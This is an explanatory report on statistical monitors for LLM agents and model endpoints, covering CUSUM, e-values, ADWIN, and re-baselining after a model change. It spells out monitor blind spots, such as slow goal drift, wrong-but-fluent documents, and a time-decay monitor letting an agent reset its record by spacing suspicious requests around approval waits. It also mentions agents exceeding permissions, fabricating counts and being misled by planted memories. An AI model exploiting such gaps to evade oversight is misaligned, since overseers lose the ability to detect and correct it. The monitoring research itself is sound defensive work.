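An echo-state network then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. This is a neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only a final linear layer has to be fitted. Dubey fitted that layer on healthy runs alone, so the monitor learns how a healthy run usually continues and needs no examples of failure. The fitting took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

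The software divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs, squares it, and takes the largest result as the step's surprise. Separate CUSUMs for text, uncertainty and actions standardise these surprises, subtract an allowance from each, and add up the results. The highest of the three sums is the run's score. Averaging all 43 numbers instead could hide a change confined to the four uncertainty values.

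To set the limit, Dubey recorded the highest score each healthy validation run reached. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is the value that 95% of those runs stayed below. This rate is per run, whereas the false-alarm rates in earlier sections are per check. An operator with 1,000 healthy runs a day should expect about 50 false alarms at this setting, however many steps the runs contain.

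A low false-alarm budget requires a large validation set. If the limit is set at the highest score among the healthy validation runs, a 5% budget requires at least 19 runs and a 1% budget at least 99, by the same ranking argument as for the four past Tuesdays.

On simulated telemetry, using three separate sums mattered more than the choice of network. A conventional recurrent network with the same sums outperformed the echo-state network.

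The monitor needs less than a millisecond per step, so it can run continuously. It also doesn't depend on token probabilities, which some model providers withhold. Removing the uncertainty values from four of the datasets barely changed the results. Structured tool results matter more, because the monitor can't use results that aren't in the telemetry.

### Which failures the monitor caught

Detection varied greatly with the type of failure and with the dataset. Across nine sets of runs, Dubey found these ranges:

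| Injected failure | Share of failed runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping (the agent repeats itself) | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade (errors spread from one tool call to the next) | 17–100%, at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Goal drift (the agent abruptly changes its goal) | 66–86% in four of the five sets that contain it |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

Loops and tool errors change what the agent does. But an agent that receives the wrong document may summarise it as fluently as the right one, in the usual number of steps and without an error, so the monitor has little to detect.

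Dubey therefore added nine measures of content, such as whether a search result resembles the query and whether a result is in a valid format. In pooled results from ten datasets, these measures raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% and of behavioural failures from 74% to 79%. They still can't detect a wrong number in the right format. If a price list gives $40 instead of $90, only a comparison with another source will show the error.

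Every monitor based on step-by-step surprise also missed a slow change of goal. If each step follows plausibly from the one before, the prediction errors stay small. The CUSUM subtracts its allowance from each error before adding it to the total, so accumulation helps only when the average error is larger than the allowance.

The monitors did much worse on failures that were not deliberately injected. Dubey ran agents 30 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and found 11 failures. In seven the agent stopped without completing the task, in three it made up a count, and in one it mixed up retrieved material. The monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Their scores ranked failed runs no higher than healthy ones, and often lower. Even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature, the monitors raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven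 failures are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but they are a reason not to assume that the injected-failure results apply to ordinary use.

Simple checks did better on some of these failures. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or only a tool call caught all seven unfinished runs, with no false alarms among the 30. In another test, Dubey used checks that recompute the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirm that it made every required call. These caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms (17%).

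Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in those same runs, so a second test used 120 new runs. The checks caught 93% of the failures in the new runs, again with no false alarms. They suit tasks that have a total to recompute and a known list of required calls. An agent that answers open questions often has neither. For that agent, a statistical monitor may be the only automatic option other than having a second model review each step.

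### Why accumulation needs long runs

Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless one, which measures how far each step lies from typical healthy steps and ignores the steps before it. Over 1,002 runs with injected failures, the CUSUM monitor's advantage depended on how long the run continued after the failure began:

| Steps remaining after the failure began | Detection rate of the CUSUM monitor minus that of the memoryless one |
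|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | +14 |
| 9 or more | +40 |

On two datasets of short runs, the memoryless monitor ranked runs better. Its AUROC was 0.848 on one of them, against 0.777 for the CUSUM monitor. (AUROC is the ROC AUC of the previous section, calculated here for whole runs, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.)

The theory of CUSUM explains this pattern. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a version of a standard result: the average delay is at most about the limit divided by the information that each observation provides about the change. For a normally distributed value whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, that information is δ²/2. With a limit of 5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is about

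5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 observations

which is close to the 10.4 in the published table. If a run ends three steps after the failure begins, there is usually time to detect only shifts of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

Lowering the limit shortens the delay but makes false alarms much more frequent. By the same theory, when the CUSUM sums these log-likelihood ratios, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least e^h, where h is the limit. That minimum is about 148 observations at a limit of 5. Lowering the limit to 2 cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation to about four observations, but it also cuts the minimum to about seven. The actual average is usually longer than the minimum, but it shrinks in the same way as the limit falls.

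After a repair, engineers sometimes give the sum a head start by setting it to half the limit instead of zero, in case the repair has failed. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. Dubey's CUSUM starts every run at zero, so a head start might help it detect failures present from the first step. It would help little with failures that begin later, because the sum soon falls back towards zero in a healthy stretch.

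A monitor can also accumulate evidence over tokens instead of steps. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a CUSUM to the tokens of a single answer to find where a model begins to make things up. In the cases it detected, the delay was 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a method that scores each token separately at the same false-alarm rate. A three-step run can contain hundreds of tokens, so token-level monitoring may provide evidence that step-level telemetry lacks, but only if the failure shows up in the tokens.

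A long healthy run has more chances of a false alarm than a short one, because the highest score a run has reached can only stay the same or rise as the run continues. If failed runs also tend to be longer, a score may appear to detect failure when it mostly measures length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared several signals and found that only activations, the values inside the language model while it runs, could be distinguished from transcript length. Operators who use a model through a provider usually can't see activations, but they can compare runs of similar length or check how well the number of steps alone predicts failure.

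### Using the monitor on another model

Dubey also fitted a monitor on healthy runs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, keeping the tasks, tools and injected failures the same. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. A monitor fitted on Llama's own healthy runs reached 0.885, so the failures were detectable, but not with the baseline from Qwen.

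A new model may phrase its steps differently, write longer outputs or call tools in another order. A monitor fitted on the old model scores all of these changes as surprising, and the CUSUM adds up those scores in healthy and failed runs alike. Raising the limit would reduce the false alarms, but it would not restore the monitor's ability to rank failed runs above healthy ones. The operator has to find out that the model has changed and then refit the predictor.

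Fitting takes seconds, so most of the effort goes into collecting runs and confirming that they are healthy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that a monitor that reads activations stayed useful when about 30% of the runs in its calibration set were unrecognised failures, and that its calibration was stable with as few as five trusted runs. Dubey's monitor uses different data, so these results may not apply to it. Five runs are also too few to keep the false-alarm rate within 5%, which requires at least 19.

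Dubey warns that the healthy runs must match the conditions of use in temperature, tools and typical response times as well as model. A second swap, from the larger Qwen model to the smaller one, also gave results near chance. This result is weaker evidence about calibration, because a monitor fitted on the smaller model's own runs reached only 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may have been hard to detect anyway.

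The alarm limit can miss most failures even when the monitor's scores still partly separate failed runs from healthy ones. Dubey tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, with 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs of suitable length. The AUROC was 0.745, but with the limit set to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures. AUROC measures how failed runs score against all healthy runs, but a strict limit catches only those that score as high as the highest-scoring healthy ones, so most failed runs could score above the typical healthy run and still stay below the limit.

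At that setting, the monitor's alarms would have been about as useful to an investigator as choosing runs at random. A detection rate of 4.8% means about 37 real alarms. If the monitor kept to its false-alarm budget, it also raised about 56 false ones, so about 40% of its alarms were real. Failed runs make up 41% of the whole collection.

The length of the runs explains much of this. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure, and the monitor detected none of these. Only 53 failed runs had at least nine steps left when the failure started. The monitor detected about half of them, which accounts for roughly 27 of its 37 detections.

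It is harder to explain why the ranking still worked on a different project but not with a different model. Dubey describes the AFTraj result as a transfer without any adjustment. Swapping one small model for another reduced the AUROC to 0.527, so a completely different set of agents might be expected to do the same. One possible explanation is that healthy and failed runs differ in length.

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 on a third collection, ATBench, which labels runs as safe or unsafe, and it detected 31.1% of the unsafe runs. It caught about half of the cases in which an agent used more permissions than it needed, but only 3.8% of those in which an agent gave inaccurate information. This matches the pattern for injected failures, and Dubey didn't write ATBench's labels.

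Other researchers have found similar problems with different monitors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested monitors that read activations to predict properties of a model's output. On one dataset, moving a monitor to another model reduced its AUROC from 0.998 to 0.723. Its detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate fell further, from 99.5% to 61.6%, and calibration raised it only to 76.0%. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a study of monitors for tool-using agents, describes a monitor that ranked replayed cases almost perfectly but classified them poorly at the default threshold of 0.5. An operator who buys a monitor should therefore ask for its detection rate at a stated threshold, measured on their own agent, as well as its AUROC.

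*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an agent's behaviour more simply, as moves between a small number of states. Its monitor uses rules that involve no trained neural network. One rule raises an alarm when the agent stays in the same state for at least five steps. The monitor worked on two datasets but raised too many alarms on two others, where the states were too coarse to separate types of failure. The rules also needed tuning for each dataset.

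### Seconds or actions

Dubey's CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per step, whether the step took one second or ten minutes. Other monitors reduce the weight of old evidence as time passes, for example by halving it every few minutes. The two designs are equivalent when observations arrive at equal intervals, as in an hourly series, but an agent may take two actions within a second and then wait an hour for a person's approval.

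*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) began with a mistake in an earlier paper by the same author, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026). The earlier paper tested a monitor that models an agent's "frustration" as a number that rises after errors and other setbacks and is supposed to fade over time. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly on five runs. Modgil later discovered that the software had set the time between actions to zero, so the number had never faded.

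The new study replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, each with 25 to 59 actions. It kept the agent's behaviour the same and varied the time between actions from zero to ten minutes. Frustration had a resting level of 0.10, and any excess above that level halved every 150 seconds. The alarm was on whenever frustration was at least 0.7.

| Seconds per action | Runs that ever reached the limit | Runs that then stayed above it at least 90% of the time | Median alarms per run |
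|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm comes on and stays on when each action takes one second, but almost never comes on when each takes a minute or more. The change between these extremes is so abrupt that the alarm did not reliably mark a particular moment in the run at any speed tested.

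The cause is a balance between what each action adds and what fades before the next one. Write T for the half-life, Δt for the time between actions, θ for the limit and B for the resting level. When frustration is at the limit, the amount that fades between two actions is

(1 − 2^(−Δt/T)) · (θ − B)

At one second per action, about 0.003 (0.0046 × 0.6) fades with each action. In the 20 runs, actions added between 0.015 and 0.036 on average, at least five times the amount that faded, so frustration rose to the limit and stayed there. At 60 seconds per action, about 0.145 (0.242 × 0.6) fades with each action, at least four times what the actions added, so the evidence disappeared before it could accumulate.

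Setting the two amounts equal gives the speed at which the monitor should change from one state to the other:

Δt = −(T/ln 2) · ln(1 − r/(θ − B))

Here r is the average amount added per action. For these runs, the formula predicts a change at roughly 6 to 13 seconds per action. The predictions are of the right order of magnitude, but only eight of the 20 fell within the observed interval for their run. Errors often come in bursts, and the formula uses only their average rate.

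Modgil checked that the problem was not peculiar to the frustration model by building a simpler monitor. It adds 0.15 for each error, halves the total every 150 seconds and raises an alarm at 0.7. Even if every action fails, its total levels off at

0.15 ÷ (1 − 2^(−Δt/150))

which is below 0.7 whenever actions are more than about 52 seconds apart. At one action a minute, an agent that does nothing but fail would never trigger the alarm. In the replays, this monitor never reached its limit at 60 seconds or more, as the formula requires.

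A per-action CUSUM on the same errors necessarily gave the same alarms at every speed, because its formula does not include time. But it was far from perfect, and was in alarm at 26 actions in the study's comparison, although the runs had only 25 to 59 actions each. Its allowance was 0.10 and its limit 1.0, so each error added 0.9 to the sum and each successful action subtracted 0.1. After two errors in a row, the sum was 1.8, and it took nine successful actions to bring it below the limit.

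An operator can avoid repeated alarms by raising one only when the score crosses the limit from below. Modgil's version of this rule could not raise another alarm until frustration had fallen below 0.5. It raised at most three alarms per run in every test. In one live run of 32 actions, it raised one alarm, while the original rule was in alarm for 25 actions. The crossing rule doesn't help when actions are far apart, because frustration then never reaches the limit.

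To find realistic speeds, Modgil timed five debugging runs with OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini. The median interval between actions was 1.53 seconds, and the longest of the 65 intervals was 15.87 seconds. At this speed, the frustration alarm would stay on almost permanently once it came on. Replaying the 20 runs with the measured sequences of fast and slow actions gave the same result in 19.

Modgil has since corrected three claims about the second study. A scripted loop running GPT-5.4 mini recorded the timings, which the first version had attributed to a logging tool attached to Anthropic's Claude Code. This makes the timings less representative of commercial coding agents. The first version also reported a correlation of 0.53 between the speeds at which the frustration monitor and the simpler one changed state. This correlation disappears after accounting for how often each run produced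 errors, so it is not separate evidence that the two monitors share a mechanism.

The third correction is to the claim that real coding agents generally work fast enough to keep the alarm on. Modgil reports that a later comparison found slower actions when a production coding tool ran leading models. In the shorter sessions, too little evidence accumulated for frustration to reach its maximum. The main result still holds, because it follows from the formulas and the replays. How often operators would see a constant alarm remains unknown, because all 20 runs came from one coding agent and the timing data came from only five sessions.

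Long pauses make time-based fading especially risky. During a ten-minute wait for approval, evidence with a half-life of 150 seconds fades to a sixteenth of its original weight. An agent that makes one suspicious request before each approval could therefore seem to start with a nearly clean record each time. Fading evidence by the number of actions avoids this problem because the evidence keeps its weight while the agent waits.

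However, a monitor that counts steps can miss problems that depend on clock time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on checking agents against formal rules, notes that such a monitor can't tell whether information is still fresh without timestamps. If an agent checks a stock price and waits an hour before placing an order, the order may be only one step later. A per-action CUSUM also receives no observations from an agent that has stopped, and it can't detect that an agent is performing its usual actions ten times as fast. Operators can cover these cases by adding an alarm for long silences and a baseline for actions per minute alongside the CUSUM.

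Even when a monitor's statistic is well timed, people may disagree about when to intervene. In Modgil's earlier work, three trained annotators marked where they would have interrupted an agent, and their agreement was barely better than chance. Tests with injected failures avoid this problem because the first faulty step is known, but in real runs the people judging the monitor may disagree about whether an alarm was late.

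### Independent checks

Both studies are single-author preprints, and nobody appears to have independently replicated either one as of early October 2026. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) cites Dubey's paper, but a citation doesn't confirm its results. The work on activation monitors supports the general point that limits transfer badly between models, but it didn't test Dubey's monitor or check its figures.

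Dubey has published the code, the recorded runs and the result tables, so other researchers can recalculate the detection rates without running an agent. They would need new runs to test the monitor on larger models and on failures that nobody injected. Modgil's formulas are easier to check, because an operator who knows a monitor's half-life, its limit and how much each error adds can calculate in a few minutes whether the alarm could ever go off at their agent's usual speed.

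## Detecting a change in the model behind an agent

Dubey's monitor, fitted on one model, raised alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs. An operator who swaps models on purpose can refit the monitor. But many agents reach a model on a provider's servers through a network address called an endpoint, and the provider can change the model there without changing its name. Every baseline learned on the old model may then be wrong, and the operator won't know why.

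In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs went unnoticed for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the best estimate of how often endpoints change. For more than four months, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each answer. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable.

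No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two of the companies contacted did not reply, and two declined to share details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The alarm required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so it probably missed many small changes.

### Sending the same prompts repeatedly

An agent's live behaviour can change because its requests have changed. A monitor can rule this out by sending the same requests every time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which does this. It sends each of a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint several times, for a total of 800 requests. Each answer is only a few tokens long. Stability Monitor converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.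 The vectors from one round form a fingerprint.

To compare two fingerprints, the software calculates the energy distance between the old and new answers to each prompt. Write X and X′ for two random answers from the old fingerprint and Y and Y′ for two from the new one. The energy distance is

D = 2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where E stands for the average and ‖ ‖ for the distance between two vectors. Suppose the only answers to a prompt are "yes" and "no", coded as 1 and 0, and the share of "yes" rises from 50% to 90%. An old and a new answer then differ 50% of the time, two old answers 50% of the time and two new answers 18% of the time. The energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. If the share had stayed the same, it would be zero.

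The software adds up the distances for all prompts. It then pools the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the total, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a total at least as large as the real one. A p-value of 0.01 means that one random split in a hundred separated the answers at least as clearly as the real split between old and new.

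### Results on known changes and live providers

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves. They took a fingerprint every hour and changed the model or its settings after the first few fingerprints.

| Change | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|
| Another model family (Qwen to Llama) | 1 |
| A newer version (Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B) | 1 |
| Different software for running the model | 1 |
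| Lower numerical precision (16-bit to 8-bit) | 1 |
| Temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

On live endpoints, the system usually takes a fingerprint every few hours. If it took one every four hours, it would need three days to detect the temperature change.

The monitor raised exactly one alarm for each change, so there were no false alarms in these tests. But the periods without a change were short, and Leshin and colleagues don't report a long-run false-alarm rate.

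The live results are harder to interpret. In November 2025 the team monitored several providers of the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered a change alarm. These alarms may be correct, because a provider that spreads requests over different hardware or software can produce answers that vary from hour to hour, but an alarm that is almost always on is useless to an operator.

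In December the monitor flagged an endpoint at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the model may not have changed. Testing with fixed prompts can detect a change in anything behind the endpoint, including the servers, but can't identify which part changed.

### Accumulating evidence with e-values

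An operator could raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.01. When nothing has changed, 1% of checks would still raise an alarm, so hourly checks would produce a false alarm about every four days. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, link checking p-values repeatedly without correction to science's problems with reproducibility.

Stability Monitor uses e-values instead. An e-value is a score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts. In the same way, if the accumulated score starts at 1 and the alarm limit is 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The operator can check the score at any time without changing the limit. In a conventional clinical trial, by contrast, statisticians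 have to divide the permitted error among the planned checks, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains.

Wang (2023), in *A tiny review on e-values and e-processes*, gives several formulas for turning a p-value into an e-value. One of them is

e = 0.5 ÷ √p

If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of this formula over that range is exactly 1. Multiplying the e-values of successive fingerprints gives the accumulated score. Suppose a provider replaces the model after the third fingerprint:

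| Fingerprint | p-value | e-value | Accumulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 10 | 26 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 10 | 260, alarm |

The alarm comes with the third fingerprint after the change. None of the three would have reached 100 alone.

This score reacts slowly after a long quiet period. The average e-value is 1, but most are smaller, and the score typically shrinks by about 18% per fingerprint. After 100 quiet hours it is around four billionths. Reaching the limit would then take eleven fingerprints with an e-value of 10, compared with two from a score of 1.

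The remedy is to raise the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the method into a CUSUM of the logarithms of the e-values. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) calls e-value methods designed to find a change within a sequence "e-detectors". The guarantee becomes weaker, because a limit of 100 now ensures only that false alarms are at least 100 checks apart on average, or about four days with hourly checks. An operator who wants them to be at least a year apart on average needs a limit of 8,760. The higher limit adds little delay, since four e-values of 10 are enough to exceed it.

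Multiplying e-values also requires each new one to have an expected value of at most 1, whatever the earlier ones were. Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same baseline. If that baseline happened to contain unusual answers, all later p-values would tend to be low, and multiplying the resulting e-values would count the same accident many times. Wang notes that the average of several e-values is valid even when they depend on one another. But the average of 5, 10 and 10 is only 8.3, and the guarantee covers only one check, made at a time chosen in advance.

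Leshin and colleagues do not state which formula or limit they used. With the formula above and a limit of 100, detecting a change from one fingerprint requires a p-value of 0.000025 or less, which takes about 40,000 random splits. An operator should therefore measure the system's false-alarm rate on an endpoint known to be stable before relying on the 1% figure.

### Cheaper tests and what fixed prompts miss

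Hourly fingerprints take 19,200 requests a day. Tracking the probabilities of a single token is much cheaper and costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* gets around this by looking for prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature of zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, but these prompts switch between two, and even a tiny change to the model can make one of them disappear. Chauvin and colleagues needed only five such prompts with three answers each, which cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year with hourly checks. Checking 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, they found lasting changes on eight. Together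 AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice that size.

Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The later study selected cheap endpoints, which may be less stable. Its method requires a separate search for prompts on each endpoint, and perhaps another after a change, whereas Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every endpoint.

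Fixed test prompts are a weak way to detect a fault that affects only some requests. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, the energy distance is 0.16², or 2.6%, of what it would be if all of them did. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them from the old model, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

Some changes show up in a model's answers only under certain settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator should therefore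 send the prompts with every reasoning setting that the agent uses.

Kaplan also found that the change was concentrated in certain kinds of questions, so a single overall score would not have shown it. Stability Monitor adds up the distances over all prompts, so it may also fail to detect such changes. Finally, prompts with answers only a few tokens long don't test how a model behaves after thirty tool calls.

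### Watching live traffic with ADWIN

Other detectors monitor the agent's live telemetry. Many compare a window of recent data with an older one, and the operator has to choose the window's size. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this choice. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) explains that ADWIN's window grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change.

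After each new value, ADWIN tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a computed bound, it drops the older part. In its simplest form, for values between 0 and 1, the bound is

√[½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ)]

where n is the total number of values and δ sets how willing the detector is to risk a false alarm. The bound shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose 10% of an agent's last 1,000 tool calls failed, and after a change 25% fail. With δ at 0.05 and 200 new calls, the bound is 0.19, so ADWIN keeps the whole window. After about 350 new calls it falls below the difference of 0.15, and ADWIN drops the 1,000 older calls. At 100 calls an hour, this takes three and a half hours.

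Error rates suit this formula because they lie between 0 and 1. Counts have to be rescaled, which can hide a large change. If an operator divides hourly calls by a maximum of 1,000, a rise from 100 to 160 calls becomes 0.10 to 0.16, a difference of 0.06. With 1,000 older hours in the window, the bound stays above 0.08 no matter how long the new level lasts, so ADWIN would never detect the change. Another version of the bound uses the variance and is tighter when the values vary little.

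This problem also occurs in practice. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) used ADWIN to decide when to update a cloud workload forecaster with an average error of about 0.17. ADWIN detected no change in any of four drift scenarios. In one phase of *When to Retrain* (2026), ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of 27 tests with gradual drift. The forecasting model in these tests also updated itself after every sample.

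A detector run on raw hourly counts may raise a false alarm every evening because the agent's activity follows a daily cycle. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each observation relates to those before it. An operator can approximate this by running ADWIN on the residuals from a seasonal baseline.

### Model or workload?

A live detector registers a change whatever its cause, while fixed prompts respond only to what is behind the endpoint. Together they narrow down the cause:

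| | Live behaviour unchanged | Live behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed prompts unchanged** | No change detected | Suspect the workload, tools, instructions or memory |
| **Fixed prompts changed** | The model or its servers changed, with no visible effect on the agent yet | Suspect the model or its servers |

This works only if the fixed prompts reach the model without the agent's instructions, tools and memory. Otherwise, an operator who rewrites the agent's instructions would also change the answers to the fixed prompts. The prompts should still use the same endpoint and settings as the agent.

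Two unrelated changes could also coincide, but this is unlikely on a stable endpoint. A model that changes once every 14 months has about a 0.24% chance of changing on a given day. The two changes are more likely to coincide if they have a common cause, such as an operator rewriting the instructions because a new model has come out. On an endpoint like DeepInfra's, where responses to the fixed prompts changed almost every time, a simultaneous change in live behaviour is no evidence that the model caused it.

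The timing of the alarms can also mislead. The fixed prompts might reveal a new model within an hour, while ADWIN needs half a day to collect enough calls. The operator should therefore compare when the changes seem to have begun rather than when the alarms fired.

If only live behaviour has changed, the cause may be the agent's memory, its stored notes from earlier work, which is easy to overlook. *DriftGuard* (2026) deals with memories that mislead an agent or that an attacker has planted. Such a memory can change the agent's tool calls and results even when the model and the requests stay the same. The most direct test is to repeat a task without the suspected memory. Doing this for every memory is too slow while an agent is serving users, so *DriftGuard* trains a model to estimate the effect in advance. After an alarm, an operator usually has time for the direct test and can also repeat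 the task with the previous instructions or tool versions.

Running a prompt a few times isn't enough to show that the model behind an agent has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

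Evidence of a model change doesn't rule out an attack. An intruder can take over an agent on the day its provider updates the model, so investigators still need to check what the agent did.

### Re-baselining after a recorded change

Once the operator has recorded a model change, the agent needs a new baseline. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a strict procedure for financial institutions. Its baseline, the "Golden Path", is the average vector of the agent's written reasoning over a set of approved runs. When the model version changes, the institution must immediately suspend the agent, discard the baseline and clear the recent data used for comparison. It then retests the agent, builds a new baseline and calculates a new threshold. The agent returns to work only if it passes. Agents in the two higher risk tiers, which include those that execute trades or decide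 on credit, can't be exempted.

The procedure requires at least 500 runs to build a new baseline for an agent in the highest tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest, and people must review at least 10% of them. If a bank has 20, 30 and 50 agents in these tiers and all use the same model, one update to that model requires at least 18,500 runs and 1,850 reviews. At ten minutes per review, the reviews take more than 300 hours, and the most important agents are offline until their share of the work is done.

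The new threshold has to match the sample sizes used in monitoring. In the highest tier, the software compares a baseline of 500 runs with the latest 100. Setting the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline would underestimate the normal variation by about a third, because 1/250 + 1/250 is only two thirds of 1/500 + 1/100. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, that mistake raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 90%. The simulation used 17 artificial agents and randomly generated vectors, so it does not show how the full procedure would work in a bank.

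The procedure starts when the institution's software detects a new version number, which it checks for hourly, daily or weekly depending on the tier. A low-risk agent could therefore run on a new model for a week before anyone notices. If the provider changes the model but keeps the old version number, the procedure never starts, so the institution would also need to test the model with fixed prompts. Any false alarm from these tests could then take an agent offline, and an agent on an endpoint like DeepInfra's might never come back online.

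Not every change in the model justifies a new baseline. *When to Retrain* points out that a proven change in the errors is neither necessary nor sufficient for retraining to be worthwhile. If responses to the fixed prompts have changed but a low-risk agent behaves as before, the operator could reasonably keep the baseline and watch the agent more closely. Chishti and colleagues suggest testing an update against the agent's own requirements, such as valid output formats and secure code, before adopting it. This is possible only if the provider announces the update and keeps the old version available during testing.

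An operator who keeps the agent running after a model change may have no complete baseline at first, because a seasonal baseline takes two to four weeks to learn. If each change requires four weeks of learning, the agent would lack a complete baseline about 7% of the time with one change every 14 months, and about 18% with 2.4 changes a year. An attack in those weeks is harder to notice and may become part of the new baseline. Spending caps and bans on certain tools still work during this time.

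The operator can shorten the gap by keeping the part of the old baseline that doesn't depend on the model. Much of an agent's weekly pattern comes from its users, who don't change their working hours when the provider changes the model. Suppose the operator reruns a few hundred recorded tasks in a test environment and finds that the new model makes 5.0 calls per task, up from 3.2 with the old one. Multiplying the old forecasts by 5.0 ÷ 3.2 raises the expected load from 176 to 275 calls at 3 a.m. and from 1,000 to about 1,560 at 2 p.m. If the new model handles some types of task very differently from others, each type needs its own factor. As with a baseline borrowed from another agent, the operator should start with a wider band.

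## Slow change that a self-updating baseline absorbs

A new model usually changes an agent's behaviour suddenly, which leaves a visible jump in the telemetry. If behaviour shifts a little every day, a rolling baseline shifts with it, and the residual may never grow large enough to raise an alarm. The operator can calculate in advance how fast behaviour can change without being detected.

### How far the baseline lags behind

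Take an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day. At the end of each day, the software updates the baseline m with the day's count x by exponential smoothing with a weight w:

m(t) = (1 − w) · m(t−1) + w · x(t)

The next day it compares the new count with this baseline. The gap is g(t) = x(t) − m(t−1), and the software raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a limit. Suppose the count now rises by b calls every day. Each update closes a share w of the gap, and the next day's rise adds b to what remains:

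g(t+1) = (1 − w) · g(t) + b

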